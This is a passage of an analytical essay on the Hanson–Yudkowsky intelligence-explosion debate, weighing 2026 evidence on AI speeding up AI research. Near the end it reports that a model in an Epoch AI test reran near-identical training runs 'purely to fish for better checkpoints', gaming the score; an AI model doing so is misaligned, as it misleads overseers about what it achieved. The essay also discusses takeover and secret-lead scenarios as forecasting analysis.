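Yudkowsky did not think humans would be saved even if AIs traded with each other. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. He pointed out that comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive partner is worth trading with, fails when dealing with the partner costs more than the work is worth. He argued that no fast AI would spend a year of its own time explaining a problem to a human to get a slow and probably wrong answer. Hanson answered, as he had for ems, that AIs would protect human property because they needed the same institutions to keep peace among themselves.

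### Architecture against content

By 7 December, when he wrote "Wrapping Up", Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much of a mind's power comes from its architecture. He imagined many developers who follow common standards and share content. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole sector might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

To take over the world, a single project would need many powerful architectural insights. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times more effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough. In his own experience of AI, he had seen many variations on a few old architectural ideas, applied to systems that had too little content.

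Yudkowsky held that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and that knowledge follows from it. His prime example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of how causes and effects depend on each other, which a program can use to reason from evidence. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computing than a human. It would learn what it needed to know from a few programmers acting as teachers, and later from online data.

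Yudkowsky also saw much waste in human thought. He guessed that people could find the key insights of science at least a thousand times faster if they did not follow false leads or cling to silly ideas. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Obvious flaws show that something better is possible, but they are poor evidence of how quickly anyone will find it.

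Their views on learning were closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby gets raw data or data its parents have prepared. Hanson replied that it gets both, and that its genes also predispose it to expect certain kinds of pattern. Yudkowsky said this was much like his picture of an AI, except that his AI would start with less built in. Hanson still thought any AI would have to inherit much of what human culture had accumulated.

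Even if Hanson was right about this, the takeoff would not necessarily be distributed. Content favours a large community when each part takes a lot of work to produce and is hard to gather. If one system could easily absorb most of it from books and websites, content could matter enormously and still end up in one place.

### What Yudkowsky allowed and ruled out

Yudkowsky preferred to ask which futures his analysis permitted rather than make a single prediction. On 3 December he considered three possible and ruled out three others.

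| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Programmers with little insight build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence, and then becomes superintelligent. | Allowed, and the main nightmare |
| Programmers push a mind smoothly up to average human ability. It cannot handle improving itself, and more hardware does not set it off. | Allowed, but less likely |
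| Programmers with deep insight build a mind that can prove its changes to itself are safe. | Allowed, and the only way he saw to a Friendly AI |
| A self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and stops. | Ruled out |
| Programmers push a mind smoothly past the smartest humans, and it never understands its own workings or explodes. | Ruled out |
| Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and improve together, so the economy grows exponentially with a shorter doubling time. | Ruled out |

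Yudkowsky wrote that smooth progress under the programmers' control would count against him "to some degree", because it seemed unlikely to him, though it was consistent with his analysis. Smooth progress well beyond human ability would be a much clearer failure.

Yudkowsky guessed that Hanson expected a world of specialised AIs if AI came before ems, but warned that he might be attacking a straw man. He ruled out such a world partly because of the barriers to trade and partly because he doubted human-like skill could come in separate pieces. A person doing biology research uses abilities that also serve many other jobs. An AI that could do only biology research seemed to him like a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

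### What he made of emulations

Ems hardly figure in that list because Yudkowsky did not think they were recursive. In the comments under "Emulations Go Foom", he described them as people in silicon instead of carbon, and Hanson's scenario as "just more of the same but faster". That scenario left out other forms of machine intelligence, but Shulman thought ems would soon create them. He asked Hanson whether ems that could study for a century in eight hours, and then split into a million fast copies, would really fail to write a superhuman AI within a month.

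Yudkowsky also used the cost savings Hanson expected as an argument against him. Engineers who could make an upload a thousand times cheaper to run without driving it insane would, he argued, understand it well enough to upgrade it, or even to write a de novo AI. But they could strip out the surplus detail that Hanson expected in the first ems by trial and error, without such understanding. Yudkowsky's argument is strong for any savings after that, which would require changing how the mind works.

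Yudkowsky expected ems to fall behind AIs in a world that had both. He called the brain undocumented "spaghetti code" that wasn't designed for upgrading and ran badly on modern processors. He thought the improvements AIs could trade with each other would be immensely harder to apply to a brain. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", Hanson suggested a way for the human inheritance to survive: people might first become ems and later make AIs by moving the content of em minds into new architectures. He did not explain how anyone would separate that content from the rest of the brain's code.

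### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky used uploads mainly to illustrate feedback. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he used Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, to compare two kinds of chip engineer, though he called it a red herring for forecasting AI.

Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had been given computers from ten years in the future to work with, but not the knowledge of how to make them, the next Moore's law doubling would have taken perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen. Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to think the latest chips mattered more than that.

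The second kind is an upload running on the chips it designs. Yudkowsky warned that this was "not the tiniest bit realistic". He supposed that everyone else ran on the same chips too, and that robots and sensors kept pace. Let t be calendar time, y the time the researchers experience, and s the speed of their chips. In the ordinary world, s = e^t in suitable units. If progress really depends on the time researchers spend working, then s = e^y. The chips also determine how fast the researchers live, so dy/dt = s, and therefore:

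- dy/dt = e^y
- e^(−y) dy = dt
- e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant
- y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, both y and the speed, 1/(C − t), go to infinity. The same thing happens in steps if each doubling takes eighteen months of the researchers' time and they move to the new chips after each one.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed | Calendar months | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 18 | 18 |
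| Second | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 2.25 | 33.75 |

The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months. If the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately, as the equation assumes, the limit comes sooner, after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26.

Yudkowsky thought physics would stop the process before it reached infinite speed. He also allowed for delays. If researchers were running 64 times faster than people and chip progress stalled for ten years of their time, the stall would last about eight weeks on the calendar.

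The result depends heavily on everything speeding up together. If three of the eighteen months are spent on factory processes that no mind can speed up, the doubling time falls towards three months and levels off. Growth is then exponential and very fast but not an explosion, which brings Yudkowsky's illustration close to Hanson's forecast. Yudkowsky said that if sensors and robots were the bottleneck, the equation should use their rate of progress instead.

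Hanson made the general form of this objection. He called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models. History is full of feedback loops. Better transport, for example, allows a more specialised economy, which improves transport. Such loops had usually added up to exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A foom would need a loop much stronger than everything working against it. Yudkowsky answered that all those loops had run through human brains, whose speed and design stayed constant.

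### Minds as sealed boxes

Yudkowsky thought he and Hanson really differed over what would happen once minds could be modified. In "True Sources of Disagreement", he complained that Hanson's models contained "little black boxes" that behaved like humans but cost less to make, and that nobody in those models opened a box to enlarge the brain, redesign it or even speed it up. Hanson said the complaint about speed was unfair, since he had written about whole communities of faster emulations.

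They had argued about speed a few days earlier over Hanson's 1998 paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". Hanson followed the usual practice of combining workers' numbers, hours, speed and training into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers cannot match the original group working for a hundred times as long. He argued that anyone with chips a hundred times faster could choose between more researchers and faster ones, so they would benefit at least as much as if they could only make researchers faster. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

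Hanson did not accept that economics had to treat the mind as a black box. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", he wrote that economists usually hear the opposite of Yudkowsky's complaint, that the agents in their models are not human enough. He argued that economists could treat a better piece of a mind as a product that firms improve and sell, and they had many models of how products improve. How easily firms could improve the pieces, and how much a better piece would add to the whole mind, was in his view "exactly the debate we've been having". Economists could apply those models to Yudkowsky's AI, but they could not get either quantity from the models, and in 2008 nobody had built a mind from which to measure them.

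## What deep learning has shown about the disagreement

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, large webs of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, a computer adjusts during training. Hanson had written mostly about copied brains and Yudkowsky about minds that programmers design, so neither had favored the method that succeeded.

### Which route came first

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains that AI companies train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, trainers reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems.

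Language models count as de novo AI because nobody copied them from a brain, and Yudkowsky was right that such systems would arrive before ems. But he had argued, using cars and sonar as examples, that people work out the principle behind an effect before they reproduce it. Engineers got a good deal of intelligence from language models without first working out such a principle. They understand the training procedure but cannot explain most of what a finished network does.

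Emulation is still at an early stage. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on it. In the overview of their *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they wrote that nobody had yet recorded any organism's full brain at single-neuron resolution. They thought faithful emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, might be possible within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

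Even a wiring diagram of a mouse brain would be slow and expensive to produce. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep twenty electron microscopes running for about five years. Paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

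Hanson's range of 2028 to 2068 could therefore still be right. Zanichelli and colleagues name experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms, which fits Hanson's later remark that progress in cell modelling was the hardest part to predict. He was wrong about the order, since AI now looks likely to come before ems, without the safeguards he expected them to provide. AI may also do much of the checking that makes emulation so expensive.

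### Insight and content

In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. He said nobody could build a working cell or a developed economy that way either, because such things need good content as well as good structure.

Yudkowsky also had little faith in neural networks, the method that later worked. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he recounted being asked whether he used them and answering "I think emphatically not." One proposal he criticised there was to run neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain, which is the closest of those proposals to what companies later did. He granted that copying the brain would eventually work, but did not say the same of this proposal.

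A language model has a fairly simple, repetitive design, and most of its knowledge comes from its training data. That is close to the approach Hanson dismissed. But people have already sorted the world into concepts and arguments by the time they write about it, so pretraining on text gives an AI much of what Hanson called the "vast human content heritage". He was right that AI would need this content, but he badly overestimated how hard it would be to transfer.

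In 2021, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needed. He can fairly claim the point about simplicity. It is harder to credit him with the part of his 2008 view that called for a deep understanding of intelligence, because the builders of these systems did without one. He had also warned about neural networks that people who don't know how their AI works cannot predict that it will do anything good. That warning has held up better, since making a network more capable doesn't solve this problem.

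The size of the insights is also still in dispute. Language models have improved through better algorithms and more computing power, but this doesn't settle the question, because better algorithms can come from a few large ideas or many small ones. In an Overcoming Bias post about computer Go, Hanson argued that most innovation comes in many small lumps, and more from detailed practice than from abstract theory. Hundreds of small improvements to training would fit this view well.

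Yudkowsky pressed the same issue in a 2021 dialogue with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. He asked whether Christiano's view ruled out a jump like that of EfficientZero, a program that seemed to learn from several times less experience than its predecessors. But a sudden gain on one benchmark may only mean that few people had been working on it.

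### General models and shared methods

In 2008 Yudkowsky ruled out a world of many specialised AIs that trade skills and improve together. The first important evidence came from a program that could perform only one task.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It used a single network, whereas an earlier AlphaGo had used one to suggest moves and another to judge positions. It passed human level after three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that this favored his side, because discarding centuries of accumulated Go knowledge had improved the program's play, and one laboratory had built it without a market of firms supplying specialized parts. He also argued that computer Go had gone from posing no serious challenge to professionals to playing far better than them in about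 two years, without self-improvement of the kind he had described.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could gain on the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science had long offered simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought most real problems needed complicated combinations of such tools, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

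He was right about the limits of what a Go program could prove, because Go has fixed rules and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. In the discussion under his reply, a reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested a better test, which was to look for evidence that AI systems were becoming steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

Language models have gone a long way towards meeting that test. The same model can write code, answer scientific questions and draft an article, without being assembled from separate products for each job. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to writing short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation. Still, these systems are far more general than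 the specialised AIs that Yudkowsky took Hanson to expect.

Hanson could correctly answer that the complexity is still there, in billions of learned weights. This would matter a great deal if a community of firms had to supply the detail piece by piece, but training supplies it from text that any company with enough money can collect. Complexity of this kind therefore gives little reason to expect that the gains will be widely shared.

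Hanson did better on whether AI developers would share their work. Some developers publish open-weight models, and anyone who downloads the weights gets everything the model learned. Yudkowsky had argued that differently designed AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned, and it is still impractical to move a single skill from one company's weights into another's.

Methods also spread through published papers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test for Epoch AI in which they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Before Owen and Bye had finished writing up the results, both companies had released newer models that had already learned the human paper's details. The two rivals' systems had absorbed the same advance without anyone designing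 the common language that Yudkowsky thought such an exchange would require.

### How far one project gets ahead

Judging by public rankings, Hanson was much closer to right than Yudkowsky about how large a lead one project could gain. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with another Anthropic model. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

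These rankings compare only released models, and outsiders have no way to measure a company's lead in the models it keeps in-house. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the companies have stronger models in-house and run them with roughly 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users.

If all the leading companies hold back their best models for a similar time, their private models may be about as close in ability as their public ones. The risk is that one company stops releasing models but keeps improving them, since its rivals might not notice for months. Shulman's em project would have gained its lead the same way, by delaying sales.

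The companies do behave as if they have secrets worth keeping. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. A secret that would help a rival must work in the rival's system too, so the technical barriers are lower than Yudkowsky thought. But a firm that guards its secrets successfully will leak less than Hanson assumed.

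### AI that works on AI

Recursive self-improvement was the centre of Yudkowsky's case, but he now thinks less depends on it. In 2021 he said he could imagine people scaling a system to somewhat beyond human level without it, which made it more plausible to him that the world would spend some time with such systems before any foom began. He has also said that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly be enough to start a foom, and that he is less sure about anything below that.

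AI already does part of the work of building AI. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model from only loose instructions. Anthropic said people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in such work, but that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week attempt to measure the effect, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. The factor of two is therefore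 a well-informed estimate with a wide margin of error, and outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence behind it.

A new method can also speed up the field once without starting a feedback loop. At least one earlier acceleration probably owed little to AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that progress on its index nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, about when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

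*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their measure of error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the acceleration, because the models were tested before they had any. The figures come from one company and one kind of text, and they do not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more computing or better data.

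Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute together. If both had contributed equally to growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for anything from two to three.
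2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

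Cotra compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and says that a team of ten people would achieve less. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2008, when he objected to models that treated more researchers as equivalent to faster ones. The estimate of ten is only as reliable as the assumptions about equal weights, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported.

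Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Six weeks earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) had accepted that AI was helping to improve itself but calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Each improvement would have to make the AI enough better at research to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. METR's report weakens Naam's further claim that there was no sign of acceleration, but it does not refute the calculation, because a single doubling in speed doesn't show that another will follow.

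A narrower objection is that some algorithms help only at large scale. If many past gains depended on growing computing power, AI researchers confined to existing hardware could not expect to repeat them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone, but only slightly. He argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that computing power does not grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much. He asked the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

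Owen and Bye tested whether AI can do the whole job rather than just help with it, and the results were poor. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still failed to match it.

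Yudkowsky had expected the real foom to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. The models of autumn 2026 could not yet do this. They could speed up researchers' work enough to produce METR's doubling, but people still had to supply the ideas and check the results.

The two debaters' broader forecasts have changed less than the evidence has. In 2023 Hanson restated his view that sometime in the next few centuries, the economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade and then double every few months or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes this forecast and disputes it. METR's measurements don't bear directly on the forecast, since a company's models can improve twice as fast while the world economy grows as before. But "the next few centuries" now looks like a very slow timeline.

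*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, still predicts that AI will pass quickly from human level to superintelligence and still cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of his 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retells the story he has told since 2005–2008, even though much has happened since.

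### Shulman's copied researchers

Shulman's argument about an em project that copies its own best engineers fits these events better than any other part of the 2008 debate. An AI company can do the same with agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It needs no brain scan and can use a new agent internally before customers or rivals have access to it.

One difference is the quality of the workers. Shulman's were copies of people who had already shown they could do the research. A million copies of an agent that cannot invent a good training method might find one by trying more ideas, but somebody would have to pick it out from many misleading reports. The government in Shulman's scenario could also select engineers for loyalty and honesty before copying them, whereas Owen and Bye had to check every result their agents produced.

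The need for experiments also limits how fast knowledge can grow. In Shulman's equation, knowledge grows in proportion to the number of researchers. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, and the hardware for them is fixed, knowledge grows with the square root of that number. In the notation used earlier, with k as a constant, the equation becomes du/dt = k√e(u). When efficiency rises with the square of knowledge (e = u²), knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date in Shulman's version but grows only at a steady exponential rate in this one. When efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge (e = u), knowledge doubles steadily in his version, while here each doubling takes longer than the last. Copying researchers still helps, but efficiency has to rise much faster with knowledge to produce an explosion.

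Hanson's opportunity-cost reply to Shulman is also stronger now than it was for an em project that had sold nothing, because AI companies rent out their agents and rivals can use them for their own research. But rivals cannot rent an unreleased model, so the advantage Shulman described lasts as long as a company keeps its best research model to itself.
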